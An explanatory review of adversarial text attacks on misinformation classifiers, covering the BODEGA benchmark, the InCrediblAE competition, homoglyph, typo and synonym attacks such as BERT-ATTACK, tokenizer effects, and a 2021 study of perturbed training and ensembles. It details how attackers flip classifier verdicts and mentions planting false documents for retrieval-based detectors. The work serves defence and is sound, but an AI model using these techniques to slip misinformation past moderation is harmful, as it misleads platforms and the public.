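# Ensemble and character-based defences against adversarial text attacks in misinformation detection

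## Deception classifiers, text attacks and how robustness is measured

A deception classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to a credibility class, such as propaganda, rumour, satire or trustworthy news. Large platforms use such models in content moderation, sometimes to sort posts for human review and sometimes to act without it. Someone whose post keeps getting blocked has a reason to change a word or a few letters and try again. Researchers call such a change a perturbation if the text still means the same thing to a human reader. A classifier is robust if perturbations don't change the class it assigns. The four main ways to try to make a classifier robust are training it on perturbed text, building it to read single characters, repairing the text before it reaches the model, and having several classifiers vote.

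Most deception classifiers take only text as input, but those in *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* (Glenski et al., 2021) also take the image attached to each tweet and counts of biased or subjective words. The classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. If there are only two classes, it needs just one score, for how likely the text is to be non-credible, and it flags the text if that score passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

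### Five detection tasks

"Non-credible" has no single meaning, so it matters which one a classifier has learned. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), which introduced the BODEGA benchmark, covers four meanings, each with its own task. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a fifth for InCrediblAE, a public competition in which six teams attacked classifiers trained on these data. All five tasks use two labels.

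| Task | Input | "Non-credible" means | Training texts | Texts to attack | Non-credible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | The article comes from a hyperpartisan outlet | 60,235 | 400 | 50% |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | The sentence uses a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 | 29% |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 | 51% |
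| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies | The first post is a rumour | 8,694 | 415 | 33% |
| COVID-19 tweets | A tweet, judged against a known false claim | The tweet supports the false claim | 1,130 | 595 | 43% |

One hyperpartisan article from the site Crooks and Liars mocks Fox commentators for their coverage of "Grubergate". The classifier has no access to outside sources, so it must rely on style alone. Journalists assigned the credibility labels to whole outlets, so a sober article from a hyperpartisan site still counts as non-credible.

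In one sentence from the propaganda data, the writer asks what could justify another American war when the earlier ones "have left us bleeding, bankrupt, divided and disillusioned". Professional annotators marked 14 propaganda techniques of this sort in the data, including flag-waving and name-calling, which can also appear in true sentences.

Fact-checking works differently because the classifier has to compare two pieces of text. In one example, the claim is that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica, and the evidence puts his record sales at 140 million worldwide. A rumour thread might open with an early report that the suspects in the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo were dead, followed by reactions from other users. The benchmark excludes all the Charlie Hebdo threads from training, so the classifier has to judge an event that was not in its training data. In the COVID-19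 tweets, one false claim is that N95 masks block few if any virus particles. A tweet that calls masks "a fashion statement" because the virus is too small to filter supports this claim and is non-credible, while a tweet that says N95 masks stop 95% of tiny particles does not support it.

### How text becomes input

A model computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into units and looks each one up in a fixed list. Each entry has its own series of numbers, called an embedding, which the model adjusts during training. The units can be whole words, but no list holds every word, and missing words usually become a generic "unknown" entry. Most current language models use word pieces, which keep common words whole and break rarer ones into fragments, so "hyperpartisan" might become "hyper", "part" and "isan". Other models use single characters, or the bytes with which a computer stores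 them. In the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes up one byte and "é" takes up two. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the list can include them all, but the sequences become much longer.

Most classifiers in this field are fine-tuned language models. A developer starts with a model that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, typically by predicting hidden or upcoming words. The developer then adds an output layer for the classes and continues training on labelled examples, which adjusts the model's internal weights to the new task. *BharatGather* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation about public events in India, illustrates how much this adjustment matters. With the weights of the language model BERT frozen, the classifier labelled 58.6% of texts correctly but detected only 10 pieces of misinformation. Its macro F1, a measure from 0 to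 1 that gives each class equal weight, was 0.380. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.960.

BODEGA comes with four classifiers to attack. One is a BiLSTM, a small network that reads text forwards and backwards, which was trained from scratch. The other three are fine-tuned models, BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma. All four use word pieces, so none is character-based.

Detection has since moved beyond this design. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, survey systems in which a large language model gives the verdict directly, retrieves evidence first, or browses the web as an agent. An attacker can mislead the systems that retrieve or browse by planting false documents where they will look, without changing the post. Research on attacks against such systems is growing but still comparatively limited.

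### What counts as an adversarial example

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a text, *y* for its correct label and *x\** for the text after an attacker has altered it. Then *x\** is an adversarial example if

- *f*(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x*), so the classifier's decision changes, and
- the correct label of *x\** is still *y*.

The second condition is important. In one fact-checking case from BODEGA, the attacker took a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film and changed the year to 1987, which flipped the classifier's verdict. But the altered claim is false, so the new verdict doesn't show that the classifier is weak, and the attacker has gained nothing.

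The propaganda task provides a better example. One sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to say that the Trump administration can only be seen as firm with Russia. The BiLSTM correctly classified it as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. The sentence was then attacked with BERT-ATTACK, a program that hides words to find which ones matter to the classifier, uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the context, and checks how they change the score. After 26 attempts, it had replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier returned "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The sentence's propaganda score had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.45, just below the threshold.

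Replacing "Despite" with "Given" turns a concession into something closer to a reason. The label still applies because the loaded phrase, "the hysteria of the left", remains. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example, which seems right, but it shows that keeping the meaning intact is a matter of degree.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, architecture and settings, and can calculate how each part of the input affects the decision. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall between the two.

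BODEGA assumes a grey-box attacker, who has the data, a general description of the model's architecture, and the classifier's numerical score for any text submitted, but not the model's weights. The argument for this choice is that platforms do not publish their models and update them often, yet most developers build on the same few pretrained models, so an outsider can guess a good deal about them. The assumption that the attacker can see the score is weaker. Przybyła and colleagues concede that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, and a real attacker would probably see only whether the post stayed up. NIST calls attacks that rely only on the classifier's verdict decision-based, and those that use its scores score-based. The difference is large in practice. In the propaganda example, an attacker without the score would have seen the same verdict until the final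 attempt, and could not have told whether the earlier changes were helping.

An attacker may also know about the defence and build or tune an attack against the defended classifier. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is a harder test than replaying texts that once fooled an undefended classifier. At the other extreme, Glenski and colleagues altered characters and words at random, without searching for weak spots, so their results concern careless or accidental variation more than a determined opponent.

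Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's verdict in any way, including by making a reliable article look unreliable. A targeted attack must produce a particular verdict. BODEGA's targeted version uses only non-credible texts that the classifier had caught, and the attacker must get them classified as credible. A propagandist would want this outcome, though the untargeted version exposes more of a classifier's instability.

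An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of queries, meaning how many times the attacker can submit a text to the classifier and see its answer. More queries let the attacker test more variants. BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't limit it, so its tests can be far from real conditions. BERT-ATTACK, for example, needed an average of 910 queries per hyperpartisan article. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) cite estimates that social media allow a user between 10 and 100 posts a day, and they gave their own attacker 50 attempts. At 100 posts a day, 910 queries would take more than nine days. An attacker can avoid the limit by training a stand-in classifier on similar data and testing variants on that, but a variant that fools the stand-in may not fool the real classifier.

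*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a paper on defending classifiers by rewriting their input, notes that any defence looks better when the attacker is allowed fewer queries, and that the field has no agreed protocol. Its own tests leave the attacker unrestricted, which makes a defence look weakest.

### The measures

If a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 unaltered test texts, its accuracy on clean text is 90%. An attacker skips the 10 texts it already gets wrong, tries to alter the other 90 so that they are mislabelled, and succeeds with 54. The classifier still labels 36 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 36% and its error rate under attack is 64%. The attack success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%.

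The last two percentages differ because they have different denominators. In the formulas given in *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on training against word-level attacks, accuracy under attack counts every text, while attack success rate leaves out those the classifier had already got wrong. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the attack success rate, which here would be 40%. The same experiment could therefore be reported as 36% or 40% accuracy, so comparisons between papers need some care. BODEGA's untargeted attacks include texts that the classifier had wrong from the start, so a flip from a wrong verdict to the right one also counts as a success.

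None of these figures registers how badly the attacker mangled the text. BODEGA therefore multiplies three numbers for each pair of original and altered text:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. Its average over all texts is the benchmark's version of the attack success rate. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

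Changing "Despite" to "Given" in the propaganda sentence takes 6 such edits, and the sentence is 131 characters long, so character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If the BLEURT score for meaning were 0.80, the overall score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the attacker also succeeded on a second text with a score of 0.44 and failed on two more, the average would be (0.76 + 0.44 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.30, with an attack success rate of 50%.

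Because the score is a product, an attack that succeeds by destroying the original text scores low. One program that paraphrases whole passages changed 82% of verdicts on hyperpartisan news, but its average score was 0.00 because it preserved almost nothing of the original articles.

A high BODEGA score means that an attack flipped many of the classifier's verdicts with little visible change to the text, so a lower score indicates a better defence. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, lists four properties of a good defence: high accuracy on clean text, high accuracy under attack, a low attack success rate, and many queries needed per attack. Accuracy on clean text matters because a classifier that gave every text the same label would be impossible to fool but useless.

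Two classifiers can get the same BODEGA score even when one resists attacks far more often. If an attacker flips 80% of one classifier's verdicts at an average combined similarity of 0.5, and 50% of the other's at 0.8, both score 0.40. The confusion figure, which is the share of verdicts flipped, is therefore worth checking separately.

The similarity part also depends on automatic measures, which may be unreliable. In InCrediblAE, the team OpenFact came first with an average score of 0.75, while SINAI, which swapped characters for look-alikes, came last with 0.35. Human judges then examined 100 successful attacks from each team and found that the meaning had survived in 99% of SINAI's and 11% of OpenFact's. The judges saw only the fact-checking task, where altering a date or a name is enough to change the truth of a claim, so the gap may well be narrower in other tasks. Still, the automatic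 ranking is a poor guide to which attacks would work on people.

A low score can also mean that the attack was weak. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed robust against weak attackers but later failed against stronger ones. In one study, researchers bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one.

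## How changed characters and words alter what a classifier reads

People recognise a printed word mainly by its overall form, with help from the context. *Word Form Matters* (2025), a study of scrambled text, gives the example of "The nurse gave the patient a", which leads a reader to expect words like "medicine". A reader who expects a word will hardly notice two swapped letters in it.

A classifier looks up each unit of text in its list by exact matching. Two words that differ by one letter can be thousands of entries apart, and their positions don't show that they look alike.

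Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, tested a small language model with 124 million parameters on 110 pairs of prompts that differed only by a one-character typo. The model's top prediction for the next token (the unit of text it reads and writes) stayed the same in only 52 pairs. When Shravan computed each token's embedding (the vector that represents it) from its spelling instead of looking it up in a table, the prediction stayed the same in 61. Typos would probably change a classifier's decision less often, because choosing between two classes is less sensitive to small changes than predicting the exact next token.

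The later layers of a model can also use the surrounding words to make up for a damaged one. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, trained one version of BERT on ordinary Wikipedia text and another on text with the letters inside each word scrambled. Scrambling did less harm than expected. Sperduti attributes this to the fact that few English words become identical when scrambled, and those that do, such as "form" and "from", occur in very different contexts. But the second model was trained on scrambled text, so the result does not show that a classifier trained only on clean text would handle scrambled words as well.

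### The kinds of change

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different computer code, such as Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a". *Data interference* (2025), a study of how homoglyphs distort text collections, describes the normalization procedures of Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes. These procedures merge some variants, such as the two ways of storing "é", but they do not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because the two letters belong to different alphabets.

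Typos are visible, but readers usually overlook them. They include swapped, missing and doubled letters, slips to a neighbouring key, and scanning errors such as a zero for a capital O. A missing or extra space can turn "miracle cure" into "miraclecure" or "mira cle cure". A zero-width character can split a word invisibly because it takes up no room on the screen.

Other changes replace whole words. The replacement may be a synonym from a dictionary or the word's nearest neighbour in a word-vector space, where each word's embedding is a point and words that occur in similar contexts are close together. In *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation*, Glenski and colleagues made word-perturbed tweets by replacing a random 25% of the words with near neighbours, and character-perturbed tweets by replacing a random 25% of the characters with homoglyphs.

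A word's near neighbour in embedding space isn't always a synonym. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) points out that "east" and "west" get very similar vectors because they occur in almost the same contexts, as do "expensive" and "inexpensive". The problem persists in standard embeddings, and *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates it with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Swapping such words can change the correct label in a fact-checking task, as the altered film date did, but may not in the hyperpartisan task, where each article takes its outlet's label.

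### One headline, three input methods

An example is the invented headline "doctor reveals secret miracle cure" with "doctor" typed as "doctro". The table applies if all five original words are in both the whole-word and word-piece lists.

| Input method | Original headline | Headline with "doctro" | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | doctor / reveals / secret / miracle / cure | unknown / reveals / secret / miracle / cure | 1 unit of 5, and the word is lost |
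| Word pieces | doctor / reveals / secret / miracle / cure | doc / tro / reveals / secret / miracle / cure | 1 familiar unit becomes 2 fragments |
| Bytes | 34 bytes, including 4 spaces | 34 bytes | 2 bytes of 34 |

When a classifier reads whole words, a typo affects only one position, but the model loses all information about that word. If "miracle" also contained a typo, the model would receive the same "unknown" entry twice and could not tell the two words apart.

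A tokenizer that splits words into pieces usually preserves part of a misspelled word. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the multilingual version of BERT splits a misspelling of "doctor" into "doc" and "tro". The fragment "doc" may still suggest a doctor, but it also occurs in text about documents, and "tro" means little by itself. The classifier no longer receives the embedding it learned to use for "doctor".

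When the text is split into bytes, 32 of the 34 are unchanged. The classifier may still change its prediction if it hasn't learned that the altered sequence means the same as the original.

A homoglyph has a similar effect. If a Cyrillic "о" replaces the first "o" in "doctor", a whole-word list again returns "unknown". A word-piece tokenizer, which cuts words into pieces, can no longer match any piece that includes the original Latin letter, so it has to build the word from pieces around the Cyrillic one. If its list lacks the Cyrillic letter, it uses bytes or an "unknown" entry instead. In the byte sequence, the Cyrillic letter's two bytes replace one byte, and the other 33 stay the same.

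### How many words a random change reaches

One typo in a headline is a mild disturbance. Replacing a quarter of all characters, as Glenski and colleagues did, is a severe one. If each character has a 75% chance of being left alone, a word of *n* letters stays intact with probability

0.75^*n*

This comes to 32% for four letters, 24% for five, 18% for six and 13% for seven. (If a program replaces exactly a quarter of a tweet's characters, the probabilities are slightly lower.)

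On average, about one of the five words in the headline above survives intact, since the probabilities 0.18 + 0.13 + 0.18 + 0.13 + 0.32 sum to about 0.94. There is a 35% chance that no word survives. All five survive about once in 5,600 attempts, although every version looks the same as the original to a human reader.

Replacing a quarter of the words leaves three quarters of them intact, whatever their length. In this headline, an average of 3.75 words stay intact, compared with 0.94 in the character condition. Both conditions in the 2021 study use a rate of 25%, but the character condition damages more than three times as many words. A character rate of about 5.6% would damage a quarter of five-letter words. Any comparison between the two conditions therefore reflects the amount of damage as well as its kind.

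### Measuring the damage to tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared how character and word changes affect the token sequence, using tokenizers from five families, including those of BERT-type models, GPT-2 and Llama. In one condition, each character had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. In the other, each word had a 10% chance of being deleted. They counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the altered sequence from the original, and divided by the original length.

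Character noise gave distances of 0.66 to 0.86, and word deletion gave 0.09 to 0.11. The ratio of character-noise distance to word-deletion distance ranged from 6.2 for the Qwen2.5 tokenizer to 9.8 for that of a T5-based model, and was 7.8 for the tokenizer used by BERT-type models. At higher noise rates, the ratio fell towards 4.

The ratio compares character edits and word deletions made at the same rate, although Tao and colleagues present it as the effect of a single character edit. When 10% of characters are edited, about 41% of five-letter words have at least one changed character, whereas deleting words at the same rate affects only 10% of words. The gap per edit is much smaller, since one changed character moved 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one deleted word moved 1.0 to 1.7. A character edit is still roughly two or three times as disruptive as a word deletion, but much of the rest of the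 ratio comes from the number of words affected.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They kept the share of altered characters constant but grouped the changes into longer and longer runs, which affected fewer words. The distance per token fell from 0.73 for single characters to 0.36 for runs of twelve characters.

The damage also lowers model performance. On a sentence-similarity task, nine models kept 87–89% of their score on clean text when a tenth of the words were missing, but only 51–63% when a tenth of the characters were wrong. The models also differed more from one another under character noise, though the differences were about half as large among models that shared a tokenizer.

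The word edit in these experiments was a deletion, which doesn't closely approximate replacing a word with a synonym. The token count also doesn't measure how much each token matters. When Tao and colleagues matched the two kinds of change for token distance, the word edit shifted the model's representation of the text about three times as far as the character edit did. All the texts were in English, the noise was random, and none of the models was a deception classifier.

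*SuTRA* (2026) provides some evidence for other languages, having tested 10,000 words each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. After small changes to spelling or word endings, a common tokenization method split the words into pieces that overlapped only 31–39% with the original pieces (100% would mean they were identical).

### Does a different tokenizer help?

Tao and colleagues compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues removed most of those differences by training 14 language models of about a billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer but the same architecture, training data sources and starting values. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as how many days are in a week, and on altered versions of them. The accuracy drops below are relative, so a fall from 90% to 81% counts as 10%.

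| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" | Drop under English noise | Drop under English homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | do / ctor | doc / tro | 11% | 5% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 6 bytes | 6 bytes | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct / ro | 14% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do / ct / ro | 15% | 12% |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc / tro | 18% | 8% |
| Aya | doctor | doct / ro | 19% | 28% |

Altıntaş and colleagues observe that noise tends to affect tokenizers that keep words whole more severely, because one wrong character turns a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Noise has less effect on a tokenizer that already cuts words into small units. The top and bottom rows of the table fit this account, but the middle rows fit it less well. For example, Llama's tokenizer breaks "doctro" into more fragments than any other word-piece tokenizer in the table, yet its model ranks in the middle.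 The benchmark measures lost accuracy and doesn't count fragments, and across all 14 tokenizers the average number of tokens per word did not significantly predict the results.

ByT5, which reads bytes, had a drop close to the 15% average on noisy English text, although it was among the best three when the other languages were included. TokenMonster, a word-piece tokenizer designed to give the same word the same tokens wherever it appears, had the smallest drop in English, at 10%. However, its model was less accurate on the clean English questions, at 88% against an average of 95%.

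Larger models were only slightly more robust. With the Llama tokenizer, the average drop across all kinds of change was 26% at 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. These are small models answering quiz questions, only 40 of which were used for the English part, so the exact ranking is weak evidence about deception classifiers. The results better support the finding that the choice of tokenizer affects robustness even when nearly everything else is equal.

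### When the tokens stay familiar

One of the altered quiz questions asks for the number of days in a "weak", and 6 of the 14 models answered it wrongly because of the change. Both "week" and "weak" are ordinary tokens, so the altered word isn't split into fragments, but it has a different meaning.

Replacing a word with a synonym causes a related problem. If "miracle cure" becomes "remarkable cure", every token is still a common word. But a classifier may have learned that "miracle" is typical of unreliable health news, and the change removes that cue. The swap of "Despite" for "Given" in the propaganda example also worked without any misspelling.

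Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how much deception classifiers rely on surface cues. They had a language model rewrite true and false texts in simple or complex words, so that word choice correlated with the label in training, and then changed that correlation in the test texts. BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 7.0%. This is far below the accuracy of guessing, so the classifier had largely learned to detect word choice.

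The researchers had planted that cue, which makes this an extreme case, but similar cues also occur naturally. Wan and colleagues chose training and test texts from Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, so that the link between emotional tone and credibility differed between the two sets. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 31.0% accurate, compared with 89.7% after training on a random selection of the same size.

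*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that attack programs consistently replaced words with ones that were rarer in the classifier's training data. A substitute can be common in English but still rare in that data.

Many substitutes are also not synonyms. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed paid raters individual substitutions from four attack programs and asked whether they agreed that each one preserved the meaning. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of the substitutions shown in context from TextFooler, the best program, and for 7% of those from BERT-ATTACK.

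A successful attack usually changes several words, and every change must be acceptable for the text to keep its meaning. If each change has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that three all are is 0.24³, or 1.4%. Using the actual numbers of changed words, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96–99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. The calculation treats the substitutions as independent, which they are not, but the researchers argue that this makes the estimate too low.

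They also limited BERT-ATTACK to substitutes reasonably close to the original word in a vector space adjusted to move antonyms apart. Its success rate against a news-topic classifier fell from 79% to 21%. Much of the apparent weakness to synonyms therefore came from substitutes that were not true synonyms. The estimate of 96–99% is probably too harsh for deception classifiers, because a credibility label can still be correct after the meaning changes, as it was when "Given" replaced "Despite".

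### Why a defence against one kind may miss the other

A character change leaves the cue recognisable to a human reader but puts it in a form the model has not learned, whereas a synonym change removes the cue and leaves text the model can process easily. If "miracle cure" becomes "remarkable cure", a spelling corrector has no error to fix, and a character-based model still receives no "miracle" in its input. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to treat "miracle" and "remarkable" alike gains little when a character change breaks "miracle" into fragments.

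In one of their two training experiments, Tao and colleagues found that training on character noise helped only against character noise. They trained a BERT model to match clean sentences with versions containing character noise. At a 10% noise rate, it kept 59% of its clean score on the sentence-similarity task, compared with 52% for a model trained without noise.

The separation was much weaker in larger language models that generate text. Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted the models' predictions for the next token, where 0 means no shift. Training on either character noise or word deletions reduced the shift caused by character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Both kinds of training reduced the shift caused by missing words only from 0.17 to 0.15. Training on one kind of noise can therefore reduce the effect of another, at least between random typos and missing words. Neither experiment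 included synonyms.

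## The 2021 comparison of perturbed training and ensembles

In June 2021, Maria Glenski and four colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States presented *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* at a workshop on language processing for social media. They compared which alterations to use in training text, how much clean text to keep, and whether to rely on one model or several. They trained the same classifier on clean tweets, on tweets with changed characters and on tweets with changed words, and then combined the trained models into ensembles. They concluded that the most effective defences were ensembles that included models trained on changed characters.

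They call these defences "character-based". The term describes the training text and has nothing to do with whether a model reads single characters.

### Two tasks from one list of accounts

In the 3-way task, the classifier sorts 54,500 tweets into trustworthy news, propaganda and disinformation. The 4-way task has only 2,500 tweets, divided into clickbait, hoax, satire and conspiracy. It has no trustworthy class, so the classifier predicts only which kind of dubious or joking source a tweet comes from, not whether the tweet is credible.

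The same laboratory had used almost the same data two years earlier in *Explaining Multimodal Deceptive News Prediction Models* (Volkova, Ayton and colleagues, 2019). The paper defined disinformation as fabricated information meant to mislead, and propaganda as an effort to influence people's opinions or behaviour. Hoaxes include scams and deliberately false stories, and conspiracies attribute events to secret plots by powerful people. Each class had between 18,601 and 19,050 tweets in the 3-way task and between 611 and 632 in the 4-way task. With classes this even, random guessing gets about 67% of tweets wrong in the 3-way task and 75% in the 4-way task.

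Every tweet is an English retweet with an image, dates from 2016, and has the label of the news account it shares. The labels build on a list of accounts from *Separating Facts from Fiction* (Volkova, Shaffer and colleagues, 2017). That paper's own corpus covered 99 propaganda accounts but only 18 clickbait, 9 satire and 8 hoax accounts. Volkova and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that annotators should label each tweet, but that this would have cost too much. Glenski and colleagues defend labelling by source on the grounds that the source's intent and tactics define deception. But as with the hyperpartisan articles, an ordinary report from a propaganda account counts as propaganda.

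With so few accounts in a class, a classifier can also do well by learning to recognise the accounts. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured this effect on news articles labelled by site. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, classified 97% of articles correctly when a random split put articles from the same sites in both the training and test data, and 80% when the two sets had no sites in common. Glenski and colleagues do not report how they divided their tweets. If the same accounts appear in both training and test data, their results partly measure whether an account's habits remain recognisable after an attack.

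### The classifier and the attacks

The classifier has two branches. The first converts the tweet to lowercase, removes punctuation, hashtags, mentions and links, and turns the remaining words into embeddings. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, condenses these into one vector, and the model then adds the counts of biased and subjective words. The second branch processes a series of numbers describing the image. A final network combines the outputs of the two branches and picks a class.

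Glenski and colleagues built this classifier with three types of embedding. GloVe assigns one fixed vector to each whole word. BERT uses word pieces and adjusts each vector to its context. ELMo also adjusts to context, but it builds each word's vector from the word's characters, so the ELMo models are character-based regardless of their training text.

One attack alters a random 25% of the characters in each tweet, and the other alters a random 25% of the words. The replacement words come from the embedding space of the model under attack, so a GloVe model and a BERT model are tested with different replacement words. This makes it hard to compare the three embeddings under the word attack.

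Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, had already attacked language models with a program that randomly swaps characters for visually similar ones, and had tried adversarial training as one defence. The 2021 researchers knew of no earlier use of look-alike characters in language processing. The 2019 study also tested people: when the program replaced characters with a probability of 80%, six annotators still recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. Many of those substitutes were visibly different from the originals, so the assumption that people can read a tweet with 25% near-identical characters seems safe.

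### The six defences

| Defence | Symbol in the study | What the models train on |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Tr | Clean tweets only |
| Half-perturbed training | Tr50% | Half the tweets altered, half clean |
| Fully perturbed training | Tr′ | All tweets altered |
| Character ensemble | E_C | Three models: one clean, one half and one fully character-perturbed |
| Word ensemble | E_W | Three models: one clean, one half and one fully word-perturbed |
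| Mixed ensemble | E_C+W | Five models: one clean, two character-perturbed and two word-perturbed |

Half-perturbed and fully perturbed training each have a character version and a word version. An ensemble returns the class with the most votes. If the vote is tied, as when three members choose three different classes, it uses the most confident prediction.

In the character ensemble, one member is trained on clean tweets, one on character-perturbed tweets, and one on an even mix of both, so two of the three have trained on character perturbations. The mixed ensemble covers more kinds of alteration, but only two of its five members have trained on any one kind.

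The altered test tweets come from the same procedure as the altered training tweets, at the same 25% rate. A model trained on character-perturbed tweets is therefore tested against the same attack used in its training. The study does not test other rates or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### How much the errors increase

The main measure is the relative difference in error:

relative difference = (error rate on altered tweets − error rate on clean tweets) / error rate on clean tweets

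If a model gets 40% of clean tweets wrong and 54% of altered ones, the relative difference is (54 − 40) / 40, or +35%. This figure always compares the same model's error rates on two test sets. It does not compare the model with an undefended one.

The table below gives the results as percentages. The three figures in each cell are for BERT, ELMo and GloVe, in that order.

| Defence | 3-way, characters | 3-way, words | 4-way, characters | 4-way, words |
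|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | +36 / +34 / +33 | +37 / +37 / +38 | +14 / +52 / 0 | +5 / +53 / +6 |
| Half-perturbed training | +2 / −2 / −2 | −1 / −3 / −3 | +32 / +31 / +36 | +16 / +10 / +16 |
| Fully perturbed training | +1 / −1 / −1 | −6 / −21 / −5 | +30 / +30 / +32 | −7 / −3 / −5 |
| Character ensemble | +2 / +4 / +7 | −5 / −8 / 0 | +11 / +15 / +2 | +13 / +17 / +10 |
| Word ensemble | +14 / +12 / +15 | +11 / +21 / +17 | +28 / +48 / +21 | +8 / +25 / +6 |
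| Mixed ensemble | +10 / +7 / +7 | +7 / +9 / +3 | +17 / +21 / +22 | +17 / +9 / +15 |

The rows for half-perturbed and fully perturbed training have only one figure per attack and embedding, although each defence has two versions. The character columns probably use models trained on changed characters, and the word columns models trained on changed words. If so, the single models are tested only on the attack they were trained for, while each ensemble is tested on both.

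In the 3-way task, undefended models make about a third more errors under either attack. Almost any perturbed training removes this increase. A single half-perturbed model stays within 3% of its clean error rate in every case. It is at least as steady as the three-model character ensemble, so this task alone gives little reason to build an ensemble.

The results differ on the 4-way task, where models with character-perturbed training make 30% to 36% more errors on character-perturbed tweets than on clean ones. The increase for undefended models is 14% with BERT and zero with GloVe, so by this measure the training is worse than no defence for two of the three embeddings. The character ensemble has a smaller increase of 2% to 15%, but this is still larger than that of the undefended GloVe model.

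Oddly, a model trained only on character-perturbed tweets does better on clean ones. One possible reason is that the alteration damages most of the words in a tweet. The model can still learn from the words that survive, and in a clean tweet every word is intact. The 3-way results don't show the same pattern, so this is at best part of the explanation.

ELMo's character-based input did not protect it. Its undefended models had about the same increase as the others in the 3-way task and by far the largest in the 4-way task, 52% for characters and 53% for words.

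The character ensemble's main advantage is that none of its results is very bad. Its largest increase in the table is 17%, compared with 22% for the mixed ensemble, 32% for fully perturbed training, 36% for half-perturbed training, 48% for the word ensemble and 53% for no defence. Glenski and colleagues argue that one defence that works fairly evenly on both tasks is worth more than a separate, slightly better defence for each. That makes sense for a platform that doesn't know what it will face, but a platform with a single, well-defined task has less reason to accept the compromise.

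### A small difference can hide a poor model

Relative difference measures how steady a model is, and an inaccurate model can be very steady. The following error rates are invented, and for simplicity each model has the same rate under both attacks.

| Model | Clean tweets | Altered tweets | Relative difference | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 54% | +35% | 49% |
| B | 54% | 55% | +2% | 55% |
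| C | 40% | 42% | +5% | 41% |
| Random guessing, three classes | 67% | 67% | 0% | 67% |

Model B makes more errors than model A on altered tweets and many more on clean ones, even though it looks far more robust. Model C is clearly the best of the four, although two others have a smaller relative difference.

Fully perturbed training on words has a negative relative difference in all six cases, which means these models make fewer errors on altered tweets than on clean ones. But most posts on a real platform are unaltered, so a model that performs worse on clean text may add more errors in everyday use than it prevents under attack.

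Changes in verdicts can also cancel out. Suppose that a model gets 400 of 1,000 clean tweets wrong, and an attack turns 150 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 150 wrong verdicts into correct ones. The relative difference is zero, but the attack has changed 150 of the 600 correct verdicts, a success rate of 25%. Random changes can easily push verdicts in both directions, so the study's figures can't be converted into success rates.

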